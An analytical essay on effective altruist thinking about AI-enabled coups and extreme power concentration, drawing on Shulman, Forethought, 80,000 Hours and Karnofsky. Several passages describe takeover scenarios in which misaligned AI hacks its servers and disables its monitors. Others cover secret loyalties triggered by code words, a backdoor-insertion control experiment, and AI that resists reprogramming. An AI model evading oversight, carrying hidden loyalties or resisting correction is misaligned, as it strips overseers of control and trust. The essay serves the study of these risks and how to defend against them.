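# Effective altruists' growing priority on extreme AI-enabled power concentration

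## What the worry is, and Carl Shulman's interviews on AI and coups

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then act on the answer. It took shape around Oxford from about 2009 and first focused on cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, such as providing vaccines and fighting malaria. Many members later turned to the long-run future, reasoning that far more people will live then than live today. That led them to existential risks, which are events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

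80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good and publishes profiles of the problems it considers most pressing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (until November 2025), advises large donors. It says it has helped its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give over $4 billion, and has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, set up Forethought, an Oxford research group, to study what AI will do to society.

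80,000 Hours compares problems by how big they are (scale), how little others do about them (neglectedness), and how much extra work would achieve (solvability). Coefficient Giving applies nearly the same tests under different names. Large problems that hardly anyone works on do well on these tests, and AI looked like one. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd dates 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI to 2016, when a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

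Misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, came first. In the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, and estimated that about 300 people were working directly on preventing one (with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500). About $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a reader's summary, lists AI systems that seek power first and includes stronger totalitarian regimes among the other risks. The three tests did not require that order, since Hilton counted any permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as existential, and a permanent tyranny would seem to qualify.

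### Three different dangers

Extreme power concentration means a small group holds unchecked power over the decisions that shape everyone's future. For example, a president with an army of robots that obey every order could send it to close the legislature and never hold another election.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize power for themselves. For example, the same president might give the same army an order and nothing would happen, because the software that runs the robots has been pursuing its own goals.

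Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seizing power. Companies might replace nearly all their workers with AI, and the state might come to depend on taxes from those companies. Over some decades, politicians might then find that they can ignore voters who no longer earn wages, pay taxes or go on strike.

The first two cases both involve the president and the robots, but the robots obey the president in the coup and nobody in the takeover. Research that makes AI systems do what their operators want therefore helps defend against a takeover, but doesn't by itself prevent a coup. It might even make a coup easier, because the president needs robots that follow orders.

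A power grab is the deliberate, illegitimate seizure of control over a government or other powerful institution. An AI-enabled coup is a power grab that targets a state and uses AI systems to do the work that once needed many human supporters.

### The 2023 interviews: mostly about AI systems taking over

Carl Shulman is a researcher who rarely speaks in public. In June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a two-part interview with him. At the time of the interview, Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his introduction to *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel said that many earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman, especially on the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would result if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

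The first part is about that explosion and about alignment. Two of its claims matter for coups, though Shulman did not apply them to coups at the time. The outcomes he said he feared were the destruction of humanity and an unwelcome takeover by AI. First, he estimated that a car industry converted to robots could build about a billion human-sized ones a year, and that the robot population could then double within months, until human physical labour had little value. Second, he expected the leading AI work to gather in one place, probably in a very large company or consortium under government supervision, because doubling the computing power behind one project achieves more than running two separate projects. If both are right, a great deal of physical force could be built quickly and run on software from very few suppliers.

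In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel draws out a fairly concrete story of how such a takeover might go. Misaligned systems hack the servers they run on and disable the tools that monitor them. People see only good results and keep building automated industry and armies, until someone gives the army an order and it does not comply. Shulman also discusses AIs making threats with engineered diseases and bargaining with countries that have fallen behind in AI. He puts the odds of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, whereas in the 2000s he might have said 10%. Some of these scenarios are still AI takeovers even though people help the AIs, much as local allies helped the conquistadors bring down the Aztec empire and ended up subjugated themselves.

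Shulman says far less about people using AI against other people. It comes up in a few passages of a three-hour recording, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Shulman says the world's smartphones already have enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone. If AI interpreted the feeds, he says, an insurgency would fail against human authorities who misused that power, just as it would against a rogue AI.

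Shulman also responds to Patel's suggestion that moral inhibitions keep clever individuals from seizing power. He thinks the main obstacle is that people are roughly equal in strength and everyone else vastly outnumbers any one of them. A successful criminal cannot use the proceeds to become a million people and staff the world's armies. Even a dictator needs a large coalition of supporters, so opportunities for a power grab are scarce.

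AI could remove that limit. Shulman mentions someone who reversed the political leanings of a GPT model with a little extra training on conservative text. If the real motives of future systems are as easy to set as the behaviour of present ones, he says, people could create AI with almost any loyalties they liked. A regime with such AI would not need to recruit its security forces from a broader population and keep their support, as regimes have always had to.

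In the last passage, Shulman says that a democracy that is to survive for a billion years cannot have a dictatorship in one election cycle out of fifty if the dictator can then program AI police to enforce the regime forever. He doesn't give the arithmetic, but if each cycle carries an independent one-in-fifty chance of a permanent dictatorship, the chance of still having a democracy after *n* cycles is 0.98 to the power *n*. With elections every four years, that is about 36% after two centuries and 0.6% after a thousand years. The same one-in-fifty risk of an ordinary dictatorship would not add up in this way, because a country can return to democracy after one.

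Shulman's 2023 interviews therefore contain most of the coup argument's components. But he was explaining why people mostly behave themselves and how far-future societies might stay stable. He did not combine these points into a warning about presidents or company heads, or argue that human power grabs should rank alongside misalignment as a concern.

### The 2024 argument about coups

He assembled them a year later, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, in the second part of an interview that came out in the summer of 2024. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what could stop a government that happens to be in office when powerful AI arrives from using it to stay there for good. Shulman's first response was that it "does not seem like a super easy problem". The exchange that follows lasts about twelve minutes. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

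1. A coup needs the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and police.
2. Enough of those people may refuse that most would-be usurpers fail or never try.
3. AI systems will become able to do those people's work.
4. An AI system can be relied on to refuse an order only if its makers have trained it to refuse.
5. So once machines do the work, the protection in step 2 survives only if somebody builds it into the machines.

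Shulman argues that democracies avoid coups because rival factions each expect to do better by keeping to the rules than by breaking them. Election losers expect decent treatment and another chance. Countries also cultivate civilian control of the military and keep its commanders out of party politics. Wiblin adds that people in government do not expect the army to help them overthrow the legal order, even if they ask, and that the other safeguards depend on this. In 2023, Shulman said that soldiers and police drawn from the majority are less likely to fire on a crowd of protesters. The administrators and courts that a new regime would immediately need are likewise less likely to cooperate.

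This protection is real but partial. Many armies have joined or led coups. Shulman points to Latin American crises in which the president and congress opposed each other and the military decided who won. He also acknowledges that governments can last for years with the support of a well-treated minority. The more defensible claim is therefore that AI could reduce the number of willing people a usurper needs from thousands to a handful.

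Step 3 is a forecast, as Shulman acknowledged. He thought the subject got little discussion because it hardly applied to the AI systems of 2024, which made human fighters somewhat more effective but did not replace them. He had in mind tanks and planes that drive themselves, with robots doing the maintenance. The maintenance matters because an army of drones that relies on human mechanics, fuel drivers and network engineers still depends on many people who can refuse to work, and the argument is weaker for as long as that lasts. It is hard to say how much weaker, since a coup may only have to hold a capital for a few days, and a mechanics' strike could take longer than that to have an effect.

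Shulman has some sympathy with campaigns to keep human soldiers instead of replacing them with AI. But he expects a world with thousands or even millions of robots per person, where a military without AI would be close to disarmed. He would welcome general disarmament, but any such ban would need a way to stop the first country to break it.

At step 4, the concern about coups diverges from the usual advice that autonomous weapons should follow human instructions and never make their own decisions. Wiblin says that if all the equipment follows the instructions of the same general, the situation is extremely unstable. Shulman agrees, and thinks constitutional protections would then depend on the loyalties of the machines.

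In the Latin American cases, officers chose a side during the crisis, knowing that their own troops might refuse to follow them. With an automated army, whoever writes its principles and trains it to follow them chooses its loyalties in advance, possibly by years and possibly without foreseeing the crisis. That could be a company, a ministry, the head of government's own staff, or an engineer who secretly alters the principles.

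### Shulman's safeguards

Shulman's main proposal is a machine counterpart to civilian control of the military. AI systems should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are obliged to, and should refuse any part in a coup. This is close to what others call law-following AI, which is trained to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them. He adds that the systems must also protect the process by which they refuse, because refusing to overthrow democracy does no good if they let someone illegally reprogram them to do it.

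That condition creates a risk, because an AI system that resists attempts to change it is close to what people worried about misalignment fear most. Its resistance protects the constitution if it judges correctly which changes are illegal, but if its judgement is faulty or it has aims of its own, the same resistance stops its rightful owners from correcting it. Shulman says that alignment has to be solved as well, and he lists it as the first requirement. This defence against human usurpers therefore cannot replace work on misalignment, because it depends on that work succeeding.

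He wants a broad majority, preferably a supermajority, to approve the principles that go into such systems and any later change to them. His model is the supervision of elections, where both parties have a seat because neither would trust a regulator run by the other. He gives the example of the US Federal Election Commission, which often deadlocks because it has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions take four votes. Deadlock there leaves some complaints unanswered. It would be more serious at a regulator of military AI, because it would leave the army running on old principles or tempt the government to go ahead without approval.

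Shulman also suggests very fast judicial review, and more frequent elections while technology is changing ten or a hundred times faster than usual. Wiblin points out that more frequent elections would take a constitutional amendment in the United States. Shulman concedes that such reforms face great inertia.

### Who inspects, and with what access

All of this depends on someone being able to check what a system will really do. Shulman says that people whom the different factions trust should take part in creating, training or auditing the models. He also distinguishes several betrayals that the checks must catch. A supplier's AI might turn on the government that bought it, so that a code word makes the US military work for Google or Microsoft. A government's AI might serve a president against the congress. An AI built under a treaty might favour one member state. A defence ministry can look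 for a contractor's tricks, but it is the wrong inspector for the second case because it answers to the executive whose abuses the opposition fears. The opposition, the legislature or the courts therefore need inspectors of their own.

Access is harder, because inspectors would have to find a secret loyalty, where an AI system is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to behave as intended. A model can behave normally in every test and start serving that person or group only when it receives a signal that would never occur by chance. Wiblin proposes that each side inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch, to confirm that the same data yields the same system. Shulman calls this too optimistic, since people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software that anyone could read, and Russia or China could not find every back door in Windows by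 inspecting it. He says even a full record of the development work might not be enough, although each extra record is another place where a conspirator could make a mistake.

A country with a lead in AI may refuse to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for inspection because they are the source of its bargaining power. In that case, Shulman suggests, a weaker AI belonging to the suspicious party might cross-examine the stronger one under rules that make lies hard to sustain, since checking an argument is easier than finding one. Researchers can test such rules by training a model to cheat and seeing whether it gets caught. He cites an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to slip back doors into computer programs while researchers tried to get correct programs from it and block the back doors. They made some progress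 but did not stop every back door. By Shulman's account, the inspection that his safeguards require was not yet possible in 2024, and he urged governments to fund the research.

Even if this becomes possible, the inspectors might collude. Shulman does not discuss this, which is a little surprising, because in 2023 he described the same weakness in using some AI systems to police others, which fails if all of them want a takeover and act together. Two parties that check each other's work could likewise agree to shut out a third, or to avoid elections. A government could also bribe or threaten the other side's auditors, or find ways to choose them.

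His preference for inspectors from many factions and several countries helps here, because each one is another person a usurper would have to corrupt. But each could also leak or steal the model, which gives the owner more reason to limit access. A usurper used to face thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse on the day, whereas under joint inspection he has to get past a committee some months in advance. The machines may well refuse more firmly than frightened conscripts would if the committee does its job, but if it fails, there may be nobody left to refuse.

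### Lock-in, pauses and priorities

In the 2024 interview, Shulman also worries that regimes could use AI to fix their own values in place, which bears on how bad a successful coup would be. He notes that the Soviet Union ended because Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought much of the system was terrible, rose to the top and would not use violence to hold it together. A ruling party that used AI to maximise some index of loyalty, among its officials as well as its subjects, might never promote such a person. Dictatorships have tended to end through revolt from below or a change of heart at the top. Robot police would make revolt much harder, and using AI to select for loyalty would do the same for a change of heart. Shulman does not think this outcome is likely. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the truth, and that the world will probably avoid a permanent global totalitarianism.

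He also explains why he did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. He argues that extra time is most valuable near the end, when AI is automating its own research, and that a voluntary pause now would give influence to the companies and countries that are least worried. He would prefer a binding international deal. Failing that, he would like a race among large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety and on reducing the risk of a coup. But such a lead would also leave the leader's own government or company with few rivals strong enough to resist it. Shulman's demand for oversight by several factions and countries is meant to address this problem, so his case depends on the inspectors.

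Shulman did not say in either year that human power grabs deserve as much effort as misalignment. In 2024 he listed AI coups with misinformation and bioterrorism as risks for which many useful measures were available but nobody was taking them.

Patel's guests credited Shulman mainly with ideas about the intelligence explosion. The introduction to the 2024 episode calls his pictures of superhuman AI highly influential but doesn't single out coups. Shulman told Patel that his earlier work had led to Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI could accelerate its own development. Davidson later joined Forethought and co-wrote its report on AI-enabled coups, but this doesn't show where the coup argument came from.

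## The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, came out on 15 April 2025. It covers the same topics as Shulman's 2024 interview in much more detail, and Shulman was one of its reviewers. 80,000 Hours based a short page on the report and later that year replaced it with a much longer page by Hadshar, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems.

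The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Many researchers and company heads expected such systems within five or ten years, and the report treats that timeline as likely enough to plan for.

### Three risk factors for a coup

Institutions may staff themselves with AI that is loyal to whoever runs them. Shulman had already explained why a usurper needs many willing people. Forethought also describes how a democracy might give up the protection this need provides without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two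 conflict.

Secret loyalties are another risk factor. The profile describes the head of an AI company as the most likely beneficiary, though an official or a foreign government could also be one. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but these were crude and easy to find. Because detection will improve, the profile doesn't claim that future secret loyalties will be undetectable, but it warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and data.

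Finally, a few people may have the strongest AI to themselves. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, one developer could get far ahead of the others once AI does the research, or a government could merge them into a single project. Inside each developer, managers may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few senior people while AI replaces the staff who used to have access. Such a group would have an advantage even if the army had adopted no AI. For example, superhuman advice on strategy, law and propaganda could help an elected leader dismantle the checks on his power by conventional means.

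The scenario of an army loyal to its commander is the most plausible of these, because it requires neither secrecy nor a company far ahead of its rivals. A coup using secretly loyal military AI would require the AI to be widely deployed and its true loyalty to go undetected.

The report recommends rules and technical measures to enforce them. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into an AI. Armies should buy from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. To enforce these rules, independent groups should test whether models refuse such requests, auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security inside AI companies should hold against chief executives as well as outsiders. The report also recommends that many groups, including legislators from every major party, know what the strongest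 systems can do. It advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

Someone still has to decide what the rules mean, and an appendix to the report shows how hard that is. A president and a legislature might both claim that the law is on their side. If the AI does whatever the writer of its rules intended, the writer has too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't pose this danger today, because soldiers would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. If the AI judges for itself, someone may find a loophole nobody foresaw. The appendix offers no general solution, but recommends testing the rules on an enormous number of strange cases. Law-following AI is therefore least dependable in a standoff between president and congress, Shulman's example of when armies take sides.

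A leader could also remove the safeguards. The authors reply that removing some of them requires another party's consent, and that many usurpers are opportunists who act only when they get a clear chance. That seems right about opportunists but is less reassuring about anyone who has planned for years.

### From "power grabs" to "power concentration"

80,000 Hours' short page, *AI-enabled power grabs*, summarises the report for people choosing careers. It groups the dangers by who seizes power: AI developers, military leaders, or politicians who entrench themselves. The page has no priority rating.

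Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile that counts grant programmes as of September 2025, widens the subject beyond power grabs. It treats them as one of three routes, alongside economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The outcome she fears is also broader than a coup, because a handful of people might end up making all the important decisions about the future without having seized anything.

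80,000 Hours gives the problem its "highest priority" rating, though it labels the profile "exploratory", as it did the earlier short page. The short page had no rating, so comparing the two doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours now considers the problem a higher priority than it did before.

Hadshar explained the profile's title in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. She had first written about AI-enabled coups, but changed the framing partly because she thought it was "spicy" and likely to turn the subject into a political fight. She had also come to care more about dynamics other than coups.

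People who work on extreme power concentration disagree about what it covers. In her forum post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some worry only about one ruler or a very small group, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power. Among those who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power, some have the head of an AI company in mind and others a head of state.

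### Automation and the value of labour

The profile first argues that AI might replace most kinds of labour at once, whereas earlier machines replaced particular kinds. Wages could then fall, and more of the economy's income would go to the owners of capital. Small groups could also do much more. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people to take part. 80,000 Hours expects AI workforces to remove that need, especially for whoever has the best systems.

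Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave the same odds of full automation of labour by 2116. These two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either date. The argument requires only enough automation for most people to lose their bargaining power.

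In the interview, Hadshar adds that this may not happen steadily. If AI replaces office work first, manual workers could become more valuable for a while, and people could use that time to strengthen their institutions.

### Power grabs

The profile describes three ways economic strength could turn into political control. Its discussion of power grabs mostly follows the Forethought report, but adds figures on how few soldiers a coup can need: 150 in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

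The years for Dahomey and Ghana are right, but the one for Gabon is wrong. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* dates the Gabon coup to 18 February 1964 and lists it as a failure. French paratroopers put President Léon M'ba back in office within two days. Gabon's army had only about 600 men, so 150 was not a tiny force by local standards. In Dahomey, the leader of the 60 soldiers gave the presidency to another officer two days after taking it.

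These cases show that a small force can capture a president while the rest of the army stays in its barracks, but they are much weaker evidence that the force can then rule. This fits fairly well with Hadshar's own explanation that plotters succeed when they convince everyone else they have already won. AI might help plotters convince people of this, and robot police might help them stay in power afterward.

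### Economic forces

Power could also become extremely concentrated through economic change, without a coup. As in gradual disempowerment, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. Others call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of states dependent on oil. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil brings in roughly 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money came, or because it never depended on oil as heavily. If the lower dependence is the reason, even strong institutions would not protect a state that got almost all its revenue from AI.

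She expects rich democracies to keep the vote, but imagines parties choosing candidates with the help of AI biased towards the companies that built it, voters electing whoever promises the best handouts, and a few oligarchs deciding foreign policy and investment.

A country or company might also outgrow the rest of the world by growing faster for long enough. Suppose a country starts with half of world output, and the ratio of its output to everyone else's doubles every year. After six years the ratio is 64 to 1, and the country produces 98.5% of world output. After seven years the ratio is 128 to 1, and its share is 99.2%.

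The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, the country would have to grow by 106%. If the ratio rose by only 10% a year, reaching 99% would take nearly fifty years, a long time to keep a technology from spreading. The starting point is also demanding, since no country now has more than a quarter of world output and no company has even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. Hadshar adds that the country would have to give up gains from trade in the short run and stop its technology from reaching others, and that its own factions would have to accept a precedent that one of them could later use against the rest. She calls the scenario possible but speculative, and says much the same of another, in which the first actor to reach the resources of outer space keeps them for good.

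A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* thought it left out the most important economic argument, made by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Organisations stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work) removes that difficulty, economies of scale could become far larger, and one organisation might come to do almost everything.

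Hadshar doubted Wei Dai's argument because a mixture of specialised systems might outcompete copies of a single one, and a very large organisation might be less inventive or fail everywhere at once. She argued that even if Wei Dai is right, one country would dominate only if it also had much better AI than the others, which makes the argument a special case of outgrowing the world.

Her last point is less convincing than her doubts about the premise, because if size itself brings a large enough advantage, the biggest actor can pull ahead with the same AI as everyone else. In the 2026 interview she also says that human organisations stop becoming more efficient beyond a certain size and that AI workforces won't have this limit, which is close to Wei Dai's premise.

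### Epistemic interference

Most people would lose from extreme power concentration, so they have a strong reason to stop it. Hadshar argues that they might not, mainly because of epistemic interference. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do. Events may move too fast to follow without the best AI systems. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, and powerful actors could run persuasion campaigns tailored to individual legislators.

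80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied part of the profile. In the interview, the host Zershaaneh Qureshi cites research finding that people still get most of their news from mainstream sources and are harder to fool than many assume. Hadshar replies that this may change once nearly everything people read reaches them through AI. She is more worried about journalists and judges than about the general public, because holding power to account depends heavily on a small number of them. She accepts that AI might instead improve everyone's understanding. In that case, the gap between the best systems and those available to the public would matter most.

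### Why it might last

Power this concentrated would probably be hard to reverse. Robot police could put down a revolt, as Shulman argued, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after his death. If a single power ruled the world, no rival could defeat it or show its subjects a better way to live.

Hadshar is more cautious about this in her 80,000 Hours interview. She says she is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and that she would want to prevent extreme power concentration even if it lasted ten years. That is reasonable, but a ten-year dictatorship is not an existential risk, and much of the case for ranking the problem so highly depends on the dictatorship lasting far longer.

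### Objections and replies

Power might stay distributed anyway. AI progress could stall, developers could stay roughly level, and voters, courts and rival companies will all fight to keep the power they have. 80,000 Hours replies that extreme concentration is still likely enough to be very concerning, but gives no probability. In the interview, Hadshar argues that several of her scenarios need no intelligence explosion. For example, a head of state could fill the army with personally loyal AI while half a dozen equally good companies competed to supply it. This is a good answer to anyone counting on competition between AI companies, but it does less to show that a legislature would fail to notice a president acquiring such an army.

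Life under concentrated power might also be tolerable. Immensely rich rulers could afford to make everyone comfortable, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. A commenter on the forum post adds that people eventually run out of luxuries to want, so those who controlled whole galaxies would spend mostly on altruism. Hadshar replies that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, that secure rulers have no need to keep their promises, and that even a kind ruler could make his moral blind spots permanent. In *New 80k problem profile* she writes that she is moved most by common sense and by a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which she calls "very woolly". Common sense is enough to show that extreme power concentration would be bad, but ranking it among the world's problems also requires some idea of how bad.

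Attempts to prevent extreme power concentration could backfire. Warnings may give ideas to people who want power, or persuade rivals to grab it first. Some safeguards only shift the danger from one group to another. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes a company coup harder but also makes it easier for officials to abuse their position. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and work that a usurper would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules. This helps with the risk of spreading ideas, but it doesn't settle whether companies or governments should hold the power that safeguards shift between them. Hadshar said in the interview that she has no robust answer to that question.

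The problem might be impossible to solve, because an intelligence explosion could give one developer vastly better AI than anyone else, and what happens next might then depend on that developer alone. Hadshar replies that nobody yet knows how strong the forces concentrating power will be, that few people have tried to resist them, and that nearly everyone has an interest in doing so, including most people who are powerful today. But her case for worrying assumes that people may fail to act on that interest. The two claims are compatible only if better information or earlier warning would change how people behave.

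One commenter on the forum post complained that the profile leaves out the option of banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar answered that power could become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover much more and come quite soon.

### Highest priority, but not for most people

80,000 Hours puts extreme power concentration in its top category of problems because it considers the problem potentially very large and badly neglected. But it advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it, because few jobs exist now, clumsy work could do harm, and Hadshar knows of no intervention into which she would confidently send large numbers of people. It tells people who are well placed to help that working on the problem is probably their best option. Bearing the risk in mind is also meant to have some effect,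 since people in AI companies and AI policy often make decisions that could accidentally concentrate power.

So the rating and the advice don't contradict each other, but the rating assumes that additional people would achieve something, and 80,000 Hours says it is hard to tell how solvable the problem is. Hadshar argues in the interview that extreme power concentration could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still compete with it, because so few people work on it. That argument depends on the same assumption. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds career changes, thought the risk at least as great as that of an AI takeover. The commenter expected "rough going for the first 50 people" but still invited funding applications from anyone with a plan.

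Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to pick one area, it would be epistemic work, such as building AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting. She also wants courts, legislatures and investigative journalists to have access to very good models. Such work helps against all three routes, while measures against coups mainly address only one. She also suspects that power grabs would come at the end of a long, messy process, and that a plan to protect today's US government might no longer fit the institutions of that time. Davidson considers power grabs more central than she does, though she describes the difference as one of degree. She acknowledges that tools that help citizens coordinate could also help plotters.

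She also says that she limited the profile to human rulers mainly to keep the subject manageable. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment have told her that the distinction between people and AI systems holding power is arbitrary, and she largely agrees. The distinction still affects which safeguards are worth building, because an audit for secret loyalties could stop a coup but would do little if citizens lost their influence without anyone plotting against them.

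## Holden Karnofsky on people seizing power with AI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He turned to AI full-time in 2023 and joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and a co-founder. His priorities have shifted since 2023, but comparing isolated quotations would exaggerate the change.

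### 2023: which country leads, and who gives the orders

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a January 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists misaligned AI first and "power imbalances" second. He argues that AI might squeeze hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months. A country a few months ahead in AI could then have technology centuries ahead of its rivals', and might dominate them much as a few small European states once took over much of the world.

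Karnofsky feared that concern about people seizing power with AI was "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI", though still very important. He thought the overrated part was mainly the wish to help a favoured country or company win. He wrote that people get excited about helping the good side and are too confident about which side that is. He also worried that urging American policymakers to lead on AI could produce a careless government project and provoke other countries into starting their own.

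Karnofsky writes much less in the post about one person seizing power. In an appendix, he says there is a live risk that one ruler or a small coalition ends up running the world, and adds that the ruler might be "a crazy or horrible person". He doesn't explain how anyone would get into that position or how to stop them.

In *#158* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published that July, Karnofsky goes further and objects to the idea that aligning AI would solve the problem. By alignment he means that an AI does what its user would have asked for if the user knew everything the AI knows. Some people would still ask for cruel things, he says, and others would want an AI that spreads their religion and never questions it. He also sees no reason to think that a head of state with bad values would turn kind after becoming all-powerful. Karnofsky would keep working full-time on AI even if he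 knew that its makers would solve alignment, but misalignment was still "the number one thing" for him.

### Automated research as a source of sudden power

In July 2025, Karnofsky recorded a much longer interview, which 80,000 Hours released in October as episode *#226*. He traces both human and AI takeovers to the automation of scientific research. He says people rule over other animals because they invent things, not because they are especially strong or fast. Having more resources and defending your own ground help in a conflict, but a few attackers with guns can beat many defenders without them. Karnofsky makes this point about AI systems fighting humanity, but it applies just as well to a small group of people with far better technology than everyone else.

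Karnofsky thinks the danger begins when AI systems can do research about as well as good human scientists, because there could be far more of them, working faster and more cheaply. He expects this to show up first in AI research, and imagines a company with a few dozen star researchers hiring a million copies of them. Sceptics say little would change, because the company would have no more chips to run experiments on. Karnofsky replies that AI companies are clearly eager to hire one more top researcher even when they get no extra chips, and that a company with that much talent would also reorganise itself around work that needs less computing. He gives 50/50 odds that AI would then make at least several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months.

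Whoever had the most access to these systems could quickly become more powerful than everyone else. This step of the argument needs more support than the others, because a million artificial researchers give someone seizing power an advantage only if rivals don't have them too. Building new weapons also takes factories and, for a while, cooperative workers. Wiblin suggests that freely available models may be fairly harmless for this reason. Karnofsky mostly agrees, but notes that a head of state, unlike ordinary users, has an army to use them with. Other heads of state would have the same models, though.

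He is much less worried than Hadshar about AI-powered persuasion. He says political campaigns already put a great deal of money and talent into changing votes, with very little effect. He makes an exception for relationships, because people will believe and do extraordinary things for those they love, and some may come to love an AI companion.

### How he ranks the two risks

Karnofsky's intuitive guess is that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, but he adds: "I don't know by how much, and maybe not by that much." He thinks a human takeover would be about as bad and, if he had to guess, worse. He argues that people who would like to rule the world are disproportionately bad, and that some are vindictive or enjoy the suffering of others, whereas a misaligned AI is less likely to want anyone to suffer. He concludes that misalignment is probably the bigger risk but that the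 two are close, and that the community he and Wiblin belong to has been "just a little over focused on the misalignment risk".

He gives no probabilities for either takeover, so "close" could cover a wide range. The argument about cruelty also depends on who would win. It might be a vain but fairly ordinary politician, or an engineer who sincerely believed that somebody worse was about to seize power. Still, if extreme suffering is bad enough, even a small chance of a sadistic ruler could make the average human takeover worse than the average AI one.

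Later in the interview, Karnofsky says that concentration of power is the thing he cares about most in AI. He means a situation in which either AI systems or malicious people have more power than the rest of the world combined, so the remark doesn't rank human power grabs above misalignment. He put misalignment first in both 2023 and 2025, but by 2025 he saw the gap between the two as small.

### The head of state and the secret loyalty

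Karnofsky describes two ways a person could take over the world. In one, a head of state hands the military over to AI, robots and drones much sooner than other countries do. A more reckless leader of a fairly powerful country might do this before the leader of the strongest one. The ruler could then use AI surveillance to enforce his wishes on everyone. Past dictators eventually died, but Karnofsky thinks this one might leave behind digital copies of himself to supervise the world forever.

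In the other story, AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, but someone has secretly made it loyal to them. That person could work at the AI company or have hacked into it. Karnofsky points out that the world has no experience of a large part of its workforce being completely loyal to one person and unrestrained by conscience.

The head of state needs a lead over other countries, or at least a greater willingness to take risks, while the secret plotter doesn't need a country. Karnofsky thinks putting AI in charge of a military would be a bad idea but might happen anyway.

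### Checks that bind the chief executive

His first kind of safeguard is meant to stop anyone from planting a secret loyalty in a model. A hacker could give a careless company's model extra training without anyone noticing. A careful company would track all training and require anyone who wanted to train the model to first show a colleague the data and explain the purpose. It might also train two models in parallel and look for differences between them.

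The model would follow a written specification, preferably a public one, and the rules would apply to the chief executive too. To train the model to violate its specification, the chief executive might first need the board to revoke the policy in public. That would warn employees, customers and governments, which would be valuable even if the board complied.

Karnofsky emphasised preventing the theft of models for years, but he now thinks that protecting them from sabotage may matter more. Suppose ten companies have equally good models and three of them become impossible to steal from. A thief can still rob one of the other seven. But if someone has sabotaged seven of the ten, having three reliable models left is very valuable. So one company can do some good by protecting its own training even if its competitors do nothing.

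These checks do little about the head of state, who may not need a secret loyalty if the army's AI openly obeys him.

### AI that refuses to help, and the problem of false accusations

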